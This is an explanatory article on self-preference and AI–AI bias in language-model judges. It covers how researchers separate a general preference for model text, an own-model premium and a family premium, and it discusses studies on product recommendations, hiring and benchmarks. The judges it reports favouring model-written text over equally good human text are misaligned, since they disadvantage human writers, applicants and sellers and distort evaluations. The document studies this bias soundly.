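# Do language models prefer their own text, their family's text or any model's text?

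## What are the three kinds of preference?

People use large language models to assess text as well as write it, for example to grade an answer, pick the better of two product descriptions or sort job applications. A model that assesses a text is a judge, and the model that wrote the text is its author model. Since 2023 researchers have been asking whether judges favour text written by language models. A judge might favour only its own output, the output of closely related models as well, or any model's output. These three preferences harm different people and call for different remedies, but much of the literature calls all of them "self-preference".

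In this field, "preference" means a regularity in a judge's choices and doesn't imply that the judge feels any liking. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) make a similar point about "self" in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They use the word to mean that the judge and the author are the same underlying model, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself.

### How a model judges, and where

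*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and described two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a score. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models (8 models make 28 pairs, 16 make 120). Single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge changes.

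Later work added other judging formats. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that answer yes or no to each criterion on a list, such as whether a text avoids commas. A judge can also rank a list of texts at once.

In a pairwise comparison, a researcher can sometimes measure how strongly the judge favors a text as well as which one it chooses. Before the model prints "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each letter. A researcher with access to those probabilities can calculate the judge's support for A by dividing the probability of "A" by the sum of the two. If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.2, the support for A is 0.75. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) score their judges this way in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

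Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are the most common setting. Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions. Most are open-ended and have no reference answer, so it is very hard to write fixed rules for marking them. Medicine now has similar benchmarks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 questions from practising US physicians to eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and had each model score and rank all the answers.

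In other settings, the judge's choice affects people who have nothing to do with AI research. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to recommend one of two marketplace products, one described by a person and the other by a model, and ran parallel experiments on scientific abstracts and film summaries. For hiring, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs written before language models were widespread, had several models rewrite the opening summary, and asked a judge which of two summaries was stronger. The judges in both studies are models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, well behind those that Ansari and colleagues used.

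### One lamp, four descriptions

Suppose three language models and a person each write a description of a folding desk lamp from the same list of features. The models are A-Large, its smaller sibling A-Small, and B-Large, which comes from a rival developer. A-Large then judges all four descriptions, scoring each out of ten with no label to show who wrote it. For simplicity, assume that shoppers would find the four equally good and that a judge without any preference would give each a 5.

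A-Large and A-Small belong to the same model family, which means they come from one developer and share a lineage. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which have about 8 billion and 70 billion adjustable parameters, are also in one family. The judge's scores can show three patterns.

A *general preference* is a tendency to choose model-written text over human text, whichever model wrote it. With this preference, A-Large raises its scores for all three model-written descriptions equally.

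An *own-model premium* is extra support for the judge's own text, beyond what the text's general appeal and the judge's general habits predict. If A-Large scores its own descriptions highly only because they are good enough that every judge does, or because it marks every author leniently, those scores don't count as a premium.

A *family premium* is the same extra support, given to text by other models of the judge's family. Here that means A-Small's description.

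With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| What judge A-Large shows | Own text | A-Small's text | B-Large's text | Person's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| General preference only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Own-model premium only | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Own-model premium and a smaller family premium | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| All three | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The patterns can occur together. In the last row, every model-written text gets two extra points, the sibling's text gets one more, and the judge's own text gets two more.

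The table also shows that different preferences can produce the same scores. A-Large's text beats the person's by two points whether the judge has only a general preference or only an own-model premium, so an experiment that compares a judge's own text only with human text cannot distinguish the two. Averaging over the family can also hide whether there is a family premium. In the last row, the A family averages 8.5, which is 1.5 points above B-Large's 7, but the gap would be the same if the judge's own text scored 10 and its sibling's scored 7, with no family premium. Pombal and colleagues avoid this by excluding siblings when they measure how a judge treats its own text, and excluding the judge's own text when they measure how it treats its family.

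The boundary of a model family is partly a matter of convention. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) pair two sizes of a single release, such as Gemma 2 27B and 9B. Ansari and colleagues group models by developer, which puts different generations together, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Models from different developers may also be related. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models probably are to some degree, because developers train on similar data or train one model on another's output, and they consider how to measure relatedness an open question. If B-Large learned from A-Large's text, the distinction between the second and third columns of scores becomes less clear.

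### Position bias

The order of the texts can hide a judge's preference. Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose the first or the second text shown, regardless of content. Suppose A-Large has to choose between a person's lamp description and B-Large's, and in 80% of trials it takes whichever comes first. In the other 20%, it chooses B-Large's text 90% of the time. Each text comes first half the time, so A-Large chooses B-Large's text in 40% of all trials because of position and in another 18% because of preference. The total of 58% looks like a mild preference, although A-Large chooses B-Large's text 90% of the time when order does not decide the choice. The figures are from a hypothetical case by Laurito and colleagues.

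The usual precaution is to show the judge every pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge picks the same text both times, and otherwise call a tie. Panickssery and colleagues average the judge's confidence over the two orders, as do Wataoka and colleagues. Both methods keep either text from gaining an advantage from its position, but they don't recover the masked preference. The 58% above was measured with the orders balanced. Awuni and colleagues point out that if the judge picks a different text when the order changes, the pair becomes a tie and any real preference on it disappears from the data. They therefore treat position bias as a separate fault that must be measured on its own.

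### One word for several patterns

In its narrowest sense, "self-preference" means that a judge favours its own output over other models' output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses this definition and gives "self-enhancement bias" as a synonym, a phrase that Zheng and colleagues borrowed from social psychology. Panickssery and colleagues widen the comparison to include text by people. Xu and colleagues distinguish an "LLM-vs-LLM" form from an "LLM-vs-Human" form. The second form compares the judge's own text with a person's, so a judge with only a general preference for models' text would show it in full.

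Other authors use "self-preference" to include preference for text from the same family. Pombal and colleagues describe self-preference bias as a judge favouring its own outputs or those of its family, though they calculate the two separately. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, reports under "self-preference" every pairing in which judge and author are the same model or from the same family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the "self-preference delta" is how often a judge picks its family's output minus how often the other judges pick that same output.

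Some papers use clearer terms. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) distinguish "self-bias" from "family-bias" and estimate both in one equation, with one term for the judge's own text and another for its siblings' text, so a single judge can have either or both. Awuni and colleagues use "family-conditioned preference", and no judge in their experiment rates its own text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), by contrast, uses "self-preference" for a model's tendency to pair positive words with its own name, its developer and its developer's chief executive, in word-association tasks that don't involve who wrote a text. It is therefore safer to check which texts the judge compared than to infer from the label what a study measured.

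### Who gains and who loses

Suppose the lamp's seller knows that a shopping assistant built on A-Large will choose the product. If the assistant has an own-model premium, the seller should have A-Large write the description. Competitors who use B-Large or write by hand are then at a disadvantage. If there is also a family premium, using A-Small gives part of the same advantage. Under a general preference, any of the three models will do, and only sellers who write by hand are at a disadvantage.

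Xu and colleagues worry about a model's preference for its own text in hiring, where it gives an advantage to applicants who happen to have used the same model as the judge. Laurito and colleagues are concerned about a preference for any model's text. They use the term "gate tax" for what people would have to pay for access to a good model just to avoid a handicap, and they think it could widen the gap between those who can afford access and those who cannot.

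In benchmarks, by contrast, a general preference for model text does little to distort a leaderboard that ranks only models, because it raises every entry by about the same amount. A judge's preference for its own text raises one entry, and a preference for its family's text can raise all of a developer's entries. Replacing the judge with a model from another developer would change which author benefits from these preferences, but it would not help the person who wrote the fourth lamp description.

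### Two explanations

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others without labels. It could explain why a judge favours its own text, but Panickssery and colleagues note that a model could also prefer its own text without recognising it.

The rival explanation, familiarity, is that a judge favours text it can easily predict, which usually includes its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* notes that the preference would then be for a style rather than for the self.

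Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. Say the lamp description contains the phrase "folds flat for travel", each word is one token, and A-Large gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.0625. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if A-Large had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step.

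For long texts the product becomes unmanageably small, so in practice researchers add logarithms:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are their probabilities. Some studies, including one by Awuni and colleagues, instead report the average log-probability per token, which is about −1.39 for this phrase. This gives the same information with the sign reversed, so values closer to zero mean more predictable text.

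Perplexity is always relative to a model. If B-Large gave each of the four tokens half the probability that A-Large did, the same phrase would have a perplexity of 8 for B-Large. Text the judge did not write can also have low perplexity for it, so familiarity could produce a family premium as well as an own-model premium. Self-recognition alone would lead the judge to give extra support only to text it takes to be its own.

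## How does a table of judges and authors tell the patterns apart?

To distinguish between a general preference, an own-model premium and a family premium, researchers have each model in a group judge text by every model in the group. They put the results in a judge-by-author matrix, with a row for each judge and a column for each author. The diagonal cells show how each model judged its own text.

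### Splitting a cell into its parts

The usual approach treats each cell as a sum:

cell = overall mean + author effect + judge effect + own-model premium (diagonal cells only) + noise

The author effect is how much better or worse than average an author model's text does across all judges. The judge effect is how much more or less readily than average a judge favours model-written text, whichever model wrote it. Noise is whatever remains. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, fitted this equation to data from Laurito and colleagues. Each cell in that data is the share of trials in which a judge chose one model's text over a person's text about the same item.

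Here is an invented matrix of that kind for three models, A, B and C, from unrelated developers:

| Judge | A's text | B's text | C's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Every cell starts at 0.65. A's text gains 0.15 with every judge, and C's text loses 0.15. Judge A is 0.05 less inclined than average to choose model-written text, and judge C is 0.05 more inclined. Each judge then adds 0.06 for its own text, and there is no noise.

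The three diagonal cells, where each model judges its own text, average 0.71 and the other six average 0.65, so the difference is exactly the 0.06 premium. The premium is hard to spot by eye because judge C chooses A's text more often than judge A does, and chooses its own text less often than that of either other model.

The subtraction works because each author and each judge appears once on the diagonal and twice off it. The popularity of A's text therefore raises both averages by the same amount and cancels out, as does C's readiness to choose model-written text. In any full square matrix, the diagonal mean minus the off-diagonal mean equals the premium from a least-squares fit of the equation. If some cells are missing, the effects may not cancel, and the researcher has to fit the equation instead.

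Ecologists have the same problem when they ask whether a population does best in the place where it evolved. They raise each population at its home site and at the home sites of the others. The results also form a square table, with each population's result at its own site on the diagonal. Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, recommend the same subtraction, because neither a rich site nor a vigorous population can distort it.

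### The text on the other side of the comparison

The patterns a matrix can show depend on what each text competes against. Some experiments compare a judge's own text only with human text, which fills in only the diagonal. In the invented example, the diagonal figures would be 0.81, 0.71 and 0.61, an average of 21 points above an even split. Fifteen of those points come from the judges' general preference and six from the own-model premium, but the three diagonal figures alone are not enough to calculate those two amounts.

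A single cell can make an author effect look like self-preference. In a 2024 version of their experiment, Laurito and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose GPT-4's product descriptions over people's in 88% of trials with one of their two writing prompts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B each chose GPT-4's descriptions in 89% of trials, and Mixtral 8x22B did so in 95%. Most of GPT-4's apparent preference for its own text was therefore an author effect.

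Comparing models only with each other has the opposite weakness, because it cannot reveal a general preference for model text. Such a preference would help both texts equally. Every comparison gives one point to one of the two models, or splits it, so the average support is 0.5 whatever the judges prefer. A design needs human text to reveal a general preference and text by several models to reveal an own-model premium. Comparing every author model's text with the same human text provides both. Even then, an overall mean above 0.5 could reflect better writing as well as bias, so Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose between the texts.

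### What each explanation predicts

If self-recognition drives the preference, each judge should score only its own text higher than the author and judge effects predict.

If all models prefer the same style, the overall mean should be well above 0.5 when the competing text is human. Author effects should also be strong, because some models write in that style more than others. But the diagonal cells should be no higher than other cells for the same author, because A's text would appeal to judge B as much as to judge A.

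If a judge favors text that is familiar to it, it should favor its own text most, then a sibling model's, then an unrelated model's, and human text least. This is usually the order in which it finds them easiest to predict.

Self-recognition and familiarity both raise the diagonal, so a raised diagonal alone doesn't show that a judge recognised its own text. The sibling cells are more informative but don't fully distinguish the two, because a judge that mistook its sibling's text for its own would favour both. Familiarity can also affect scores without raising the diagonal. If one author writes so plainly that every judge finds its text easy to predict, the advantage becomes part of the author effect and can't be told apart from a shared taste.

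To test familiarity, a researcher therefore needs to measure how predictable each text is for each judge. Awuni and colleagues did this for the first 400 characters of every response. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. So predictability falls with distance from the judge, at least between its own family and other families. This doesn't show that predictability causes the preference, because a judge might prefer its own family's text for some unrelated reason.

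Estimating a family premium requires a separate term in the equation. Żatuchin includes one, but only two of the five models in the data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, share a developer, so only two cells per matrix help estimate it. Ansari and colleagues had two models from each of four developers. Judges placed their family's answers 1.27 positions higher in a ranking of eight than outside judges did, almost the same as the 1.22 positions for a judge's own answers. But the family average includes the judge's own answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't separate a family premium from an own-model premium. They think separating the two would take more models per family and several answers from each model.

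### Reading along a row or down a column

The diagonal mean gives one premium for the whole group, but researchers often want one for each model. Awuni and colleagues show why they can't get it by looking along a judge's row to see whether the judge favours its own text over everyone else's.

Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged pairs of responses, each from two different families. These models date from 2024, so the figures illustrate a method rather than the behaviour of current systems. No judge rated its own text, so the table's diagonal shows each judge's support for its own family. The result is a family premium, calculated in the same way as an own-model premium.

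The row contrast takes the support a judge gives its own family and subtracts the average support it gives the other three. The column contrast starts from the same cell but subtracts the average support that the other three judges give that same family. The two methods give very different pictures of Qwen and Yi:

| Family | Own-family cell | Same judge, other families | Row contrast | Other judges, same family | Column contrast |
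|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

By row, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks neutral. By column, they favour their own families by the same amount.

Each cell equals 0.5 + b + g, where b is the author family's quality as the whole panel rates it and g is the extra support from this particular pairing of judge and author. Both b and g measure departures from an average, so the b values of the four families add up to zero, and so do the g values in every row and column.

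Qwen's own-family cell is 0.5 + b + g. The other three cells in its row contain the other families' b values, which must add up to −b, and g values that must add up to −g. Their average is 0.5 − b/3 − g/3, so:

row contrast = (0.5 + b + g) − (0.5 − b/3 − g/3) = (4/3)b + (4/3)g

The other three cells in Qwen's column all concern Qwen's text, so each contains the full b. Their average is 0.5 + b − g/3, and this time b disappears:

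column contrast = (0.5 + b + g) − (0.5 + b − g/3) = (4/3)g

For Qwen, whose responses the panel liked most, the quality term (4/3)b is +0.084. Adding the 0.076 from the pairing gives the row contrast of 0.160. For Yi, whose responses the panel liked least, the quality term is −0.080, which offsets a pairing term of almost exactly 0.076.

In this design, a judge's row contrast only restates its own-family cell on another scale, without using the other judges' verdicts. Each judge's four cells must add up to 2, because every comparison is worth exactly one point. If Qwen's own-family cell is 0.620, its other three cells must add up to 1.380. Across the four families, the row contrast has a correlation of 0.95 with a strength rating computed from wins and losses, while the column contrast has a correlation of −0.24. Correlations across only four families mean little by themselves, but the algebra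 explains the 0.95.

Experiments that label texts with authors' names can run into the same difficulty. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* discusses an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Because the labels were real model names, the shifts may reflect the models' reputations, even though they looked like self-preference in Claude and the reverse in Gemini. If every judge gives higher marks to text labelled "Claude", that is an author effect, but it would look like a premium to someone who saw only Claude's row.

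### Strict judges and uneven scales

Column contrasts work in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues because every judge has the same number of points to give. When some judges are more generous than others, a column contrast replaces the author effect with a judge effect. In the invented matrix, judge A chooses its own text in 81% of trials, while judges B and C choose A's text in 80% and 85%. A's column contrast is therefore −0.015. It is negative despite A's premium of 0.06 because A is less inclined than B and C to choose model-written text in general.

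Blanquart and colleagues describe both errors in ecological terms. Comparing a population at home with the same population elsewhere also measures the quality of the home site, while comparing it with other populations at that site also measures the quality of the population. The two comparisons have the same average over the whole table, just as the row and column contrasts in the invented matrix both average 0.06. But they vary by different amounts from one population to the next, which affects how often a test detects a real effect. In simulations with eight populations, a test using the full equation detected local adaptation 80% of the time, while the test against other populations detected it 68% of the time and the test against other sites 9% of the time.

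A strict judge can favour its own answers and still score them lower than other judges do. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the eight recent models that Ansari and colleagues tested, scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did. This column contrast suggests that Terra is biased against itself. But when it ranked the answers, it put its own above 93.7% of competing answers and, on average, 2.22 positions higher than the other judges put them.

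Rankings avoid this problem for the same reason that the one-point comparisons do. Each judge must use every position from 1 to 8 once, so its average rank is always 4.5 and it can't be strict or lenient overall. Ansari and colleagues therefore use ranks for their main measure, which is the average position that the other judges give an answer minus the position that its own model gives it. They also report a row measure, the share of competing answers that a judge places below its own. Qwen 3.5 122B places its answers 0.73 positions higher than the other judges do, even though its row measure is only 30.2%. That share is low mostly because its answers are among the weakest of the eight models'.

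Judges can also differ in how sharply they separate good work from bad, and the simple equation doesn't allow for this. Suppose two judges both give a good text an 8, but the strict judge gives a weaker text a 4 and the lenient judge gives it a 6. If the strict judge wrote the good text and the lenient judge wrote the weaker one, the diagonal scores are 8 and 6, and the off-diagonal scores are 4 and 8. The diagonal average is one point higher, so the subtraction produces a one-point premium even though neither judge favours itself.

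*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found a similar pattern in peer review. Reviews written with a language model's help seemed especially kind to papers written with such help. After controlling for paper quality, the researchers found that assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and that assisted papers were more common among the weak ones.

One way to deal with this is to measure quality independently. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained people rate every answer and used the average as a reference score. Leaving aside a term for the quality being rated, such as completeness, their equation is roughly:

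judge's score = judge's baseline + sensitivity × reference score + own-model premium + family premium + noise

The baseline allows for strict and lenient judges, and each judge has its own sensitivity. In one of their illustrations, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and an own-model premium of 0.25 gives a text of quality 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the text and 0.40 if it didn't. They argue that without a reference score, scanning the diagonal of a matrix by row or by column gives no clear criterion for bias. That is a fair objection to scanning by eye, but the subtraction does provide a criterion if the judges have similar sensitivities. The reference score removes the need for that assumption, but people had to rate 5,364 answers to produce it, and their ratings contain errors too.

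### How position bias shrinks the contrast

Even when a judge sees each pair in both orders, position bias masks part of its preference. If position decides a share s of the trials, and the judge picks a given text with probability p in the rest, its cell is:

observed share = 0.5 × s + p × (1 − s)

As s grows, the cell moves closer to 0.5 and the premium shrinks. Suppose a judge would choose its own text over a person's 90% of the time and another model's text over a person's 80% of the time if order played no part. If position decides 40% of its trials, the two cells become 0.74 and 0.68, and the premium falls from 10 points to 6.

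This makes premiums look smaller but doesn't create false ones, as long as position decides a similar share of trials for a judge's own text and for other text. That condition can fail in single rows. Żatuchin found that Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions by position, against 26% of the others. Its own cell was 19.5 points below the average of the other cells in its row, an apparent bias against its own text. Among items where it chose the same text in both orders, the difference was 1.9 points in favour of its own. Mixtral 8x22B had an apparent advantage of 12.1 points for its own text, which fell to 0.2 when the comparison was restricted in the same way. Across the four rows where Żatuchin could make this comparison, the distortions largely cancelled out.

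A judge may also reverse its choice when the texts are swapped because it finds them hard to separate, and the rate of reversals can help to distinguish this from position bias. Awuni and colleagues consider a judge that has a settled preference but follows it only with probability p. Its verdicts in the two orders disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and takes the first text with probability q, the probability of disagreement is q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. Their Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its choices, which indecision alone can't explain but taking the first text about 88% of the time would.

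In Awuni and colleagues' data, keeping only the pairs on which a judge was consistent roughly triples the average family premium. They don't treat the higher figure as a corrected estimate. Qwen was consistent far more often than Gemma, so dropping the reversed pairs also changes how much each judge counts toward the average.

### Could the diagonal be high by chance?

The diagonal will differ somewhat from the rest of the table even if no judge favours itself. Żatuchin uses an exact permutation test to see how large a difference chance could produce. If judges treat their own text like any other, it shouldn't matter which judge counts as "own" for which author. The test therefore reassigns the judges to the authors in every possible way and recalculates the premium each time. The p-value is the fraction of these assignments that give a premium at least as large as the real one.

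The three judges and three authors in the invented matrix can be paired in six ways. The true pairing gives a premium of 0.06, three others give 0, and two give −0.03. The true pairing's premium is the highest of the six, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Even though the example has no noise, the test can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, because three models allow too few pairings. Four models allow 24 pairings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.042. Five allow 120, which lowers it to 0.008. Żatuchin applied the test to the five-model matrices of Laurito and colleagues and detected no own-model premium.

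A test for own-model premiums treats cells rather than trials as its observations, even when an experiment contains thousands of trials, because trials in the same cell aren't independent evidence. If judge B favors A's texts because of how A uses bullet points, that quirk affects every trial in their cell. Another thousand trials would measure the quirk more precisely, but there would still be only one pairing of B with A. With five models, there are only five cases of a model judging itself, however many texts each one judges.

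Żatuchin's results depend heavily on the choice of unit. A regression on individual trials put the own-model premium across three datasets at 3.9 standard errors above zero, which would normally be strong evidence. The permutation test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.14. The cells varied about four times as much as random sampling of trials would predict, so the regression greatly understated the uncertainty. Some cells also gave different results when repeated. In three runs judging film summaries, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time.

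Blanquart and colleagues likewise advise ecologists to compare the home advantage with the leftover variation between combinations of population and site, not with the variation between individual plants or animals.

### Why more models help more than more trials

The standard error of the premium shows what an experimenter gains from a larger study. For k models and n trials per cell, Żatuchin gives it as:

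standard error = √( (σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1) )

Here p is the typical share in a cell, and σ is the size of the effects specific to particular pairings of judge and author. Adding models shrinks the whole expression, while adding trials shrinks only the p(1 − p)/n term.

Żatuchin estimates σ at 0.037 from the matrices of Laurito and colleagues. With that value and a typical share of 0.7, the chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 is:

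| Models | Trials per cell | Total trials | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 0.025 | 66% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 0.019 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 0.019 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.016 | 92% |

Going from five models to eight helps as much as running fifteen times as many trials with the original five, but takes only about a sixth as many trials in total. With five models, the standard error can't fall below 0.0185 even with unlimited trials. These figures depend on a value of σ estimated from only three small matrices, and Żatuchin considers the detection rates accurate only to about 10 percentage points. Even the smallest of these designs would have a 99% chance of detecting a premium twice as large.

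Żatuchin also recommends including several models from each developer, so that a study can estimate the family premium separately, and recording which position the judge chose in every trial.

An experimenter may not need to fill in the whole table either. For a fixed number of combinations, Blanquart and colleagues found it best to test more populations, each at its home site and just two others. A full table for six populations has 36 combinations. Testing twelve populations at three sites each also takes 36, and would be more likely to reveal a home advantage. For language models, that would mean twelve judges, each reading its own text and the text of two other models.

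## Do models choose model-written text over human text, whoever wrote it?

The main evidence that models choose model-written text over human text comes from experiments that Laurito and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in July 2025. They based their design on hiring discrimination studies, in which researchers send employers the same job application under different names. Laurito and colleagues kept the item on offer the same and changed only who wrote the text presenting it.

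### Products, abstracts and films

Five models from 2024 or earlier served as both authors and judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B. There were three tasks:

| Task | Items | Human text | What the author model received | What the judge had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 109 | Listing on an e-commerce site | Product title and a list of features | A product to recommend |
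| Abstracts | 100 | The paper's own abstract | The full paper without its abstract | A paper for a literature review |
| Films | 250 | Plot summary from Wikipedia | Film title and year | A film to recommend buying |

GPT-4 first reduced each product listing to a list of facts, without the promotional language, so that the author models would not copy the sellers' wording. For abstracts, the prompt set a length close to that of the human abstract, because the models otherwise wrote two to three times as much. For films, the models had to rely on what they had learned about the plot in training.

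Laurito and colleagues showed the judges every pair in both orders and asked them about the item rather than the writing. In the product prompt, which is quoted in the 2024 version of the paper, they told the judge that a client wanted a decision and that it had to pick one product, even if the two were "more or less functionally identical". The judge answered in its own words, and a second query extracted its choice.

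The researchers left out trials in which the judge made no clear choice. Żatuchin, who rebuilt the results from their stored data, counted 21,828 valid trials and 1,280 invalid ones. The invalid rate was highest for GPT-3.5 on films, where it made no clear choice in 108 to 142 of every 500 trials. The stored runs contain only 93 of the 100 papers.

Across all 25 pairings of judge and author, the judges chose the model-written version in about 78% of product trials, 61% of abstract trials and 63% of film trials. For text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Laurito and colleagues also had research assistants choose between the two versions without knowing who wrote them:

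| Author model | Task | People choosing the model's version | Models choosing the model's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| GPT-4 | Abstracts | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Abstracts | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task and the author. The gap between models and people is large for products and much smaller for abstracts. For films, the gap is modest when GPT-4 wrote the summaries, and there is none when GPT-3.5 wrote them. In every task, the judges chose GPT-4's text more often than GPT-3.5's, by 14 to 23 points.

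### Could the models' text simply be better?

A judge that picks GPT-4's product description 89% of the time might be right to do so, if GPT-4 presents products more clearly than sellers do. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the part of the models' preference that exceeds people's. They reason that people should also notice any real merit in the writing, so how often people choose GPT-4's text is a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference quality can explain.

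This argument works best for products, because people and models leaned in opposite directions. To defend the models' choices on grounds of quality, someone would have to claim that models notice signs of a good product that people miss. The 2024 version of the paper raises the possibility that models might be "superhuman" shoppers in this way, but considers a bias more likely.

The same version calls the result for abstracts inconclusive. People also tended to choose GPT-4's abstracts, and style is a more legitimate reason for choosing an abstract than for choosing a product. An abstract can show how its paper is written, while a well-written product description reveals little about the product.

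The human baseline comes from few people, as the researchers acknowledge. They recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, and six of them judged each dataset. In the 2024 version, each comparison uses 214 to 322 human choices, but these come from a handful of people with their own tastes. If readers' individual shares varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over six readers would have a standard error of about 6 points, however many pairs each read. That would hardly matter for a gap of 53 points, but it would leave gaps of 11 or 12 points uncertain.

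The results also depend on how the researchers count undecided answers. The human assistants could say they had no preference, and the 2024 version includes those answers in the total when it calculates how often people chose the model's text, but it drops the models' invalid answers. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, people chose the model's version 114 times and the human one 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The model's version therefore got 46% of people's answers if the undecided ones count and 53% if they don't. If the 2025 figures are calculated the same way, leaving out undecided answers would shrink the 11-point gap for these abstracts by several points, while both product gaps would stay above 30 points.

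The final experiment also used only one writing prompt and one selection prompt per task. The 2024 version tried two writing prompts for products. The first told the author model to make the description attractive to buyers, and the descriptions tended to overstate the product's merits. The second dropped that instruction and withheld the title. Eight judges chose GPT-4's descriptions 83% of the time on average with either prompt. Seven of the eight chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 4 to 10 percentage points less often with the second prompt. The researchers didn't vary the selection prompt.

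The film test is the weakest of the three. The models wrote their summaries from only a title and a year, so the two summaries of a film can differ in which events they include and how accurate they are. The judge may therefore be responding to the story rather than the prose. The purposes also differed, since Wikipedia's editors write to record a plot and the judge was recommending a purchase. Position bias could instead hide part of a preference, because GPT-4 took the first option in 73% of trials when it judged its own film summaries.

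### The letter and the reply

In September 2025, PNAS published a letter about the study, together with a reply. In the letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) finds the central claim compelling but questions how to interpret it.

One of Yu's concerns is the comparison with discrimination. Employers in the hiring experiments see a name, but these judges never see who wrote a text. They may simply be responding to regularities of style that current models favour, which Yu calls "style-based overfitting". In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) largely accept this description. They use identity to frame the design and its consequences, and suggest that the mechanism may be a halo effect, in which prose in a typical AI style improves the judge's opinion of whatever it describes. They still consider this a mistake,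 because the style of a description isn't evidence that the product is better, and the same people lose out either way.

Yu also doubts that the human texts were a fair match, because crowdsourced or amateur writing may seem less polished even when its substance is equal. Yu suggests adding text by expert writers or controlling for the quality of the prose. Kulveit and colleagues answer that sellers often hire professionals to write their listings and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. Volunteers write Wikipedia, but many other sites reuse its text. These points are reasonable, but they don't measure how good the texts are. The assistants' choices are a more direct measure, and for products the assistants favoured the human text.

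The last disagreement is over whether the preference is a fault. Yu argues that if developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for the models' style might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. It would then be unclear whether to correct the judges or give more people access to models. Kulveit and colleagues reply that "effective" has to mean effective for someone. The judges' choices don't track what is effective with people, at least where they differ from the human assistants' choices, and calling the text effective with AI agents only restates the problem they set out to study. This reply is persuasive for products, but less so for GPT-3.5's film descriptions, where the judges and the assistants chose almost identically.

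Both sides want larger and more varied groups of human readers. Laurito and colleagues also leave open whether the judges are reacting to human prose as such. Human writing sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, nationality or race, and model prose mostly lacks them. The preference could therefore be partly a familiar social bias, and the experiments can't separate that from a reaction to human prose itself.

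### A taste shared across developers

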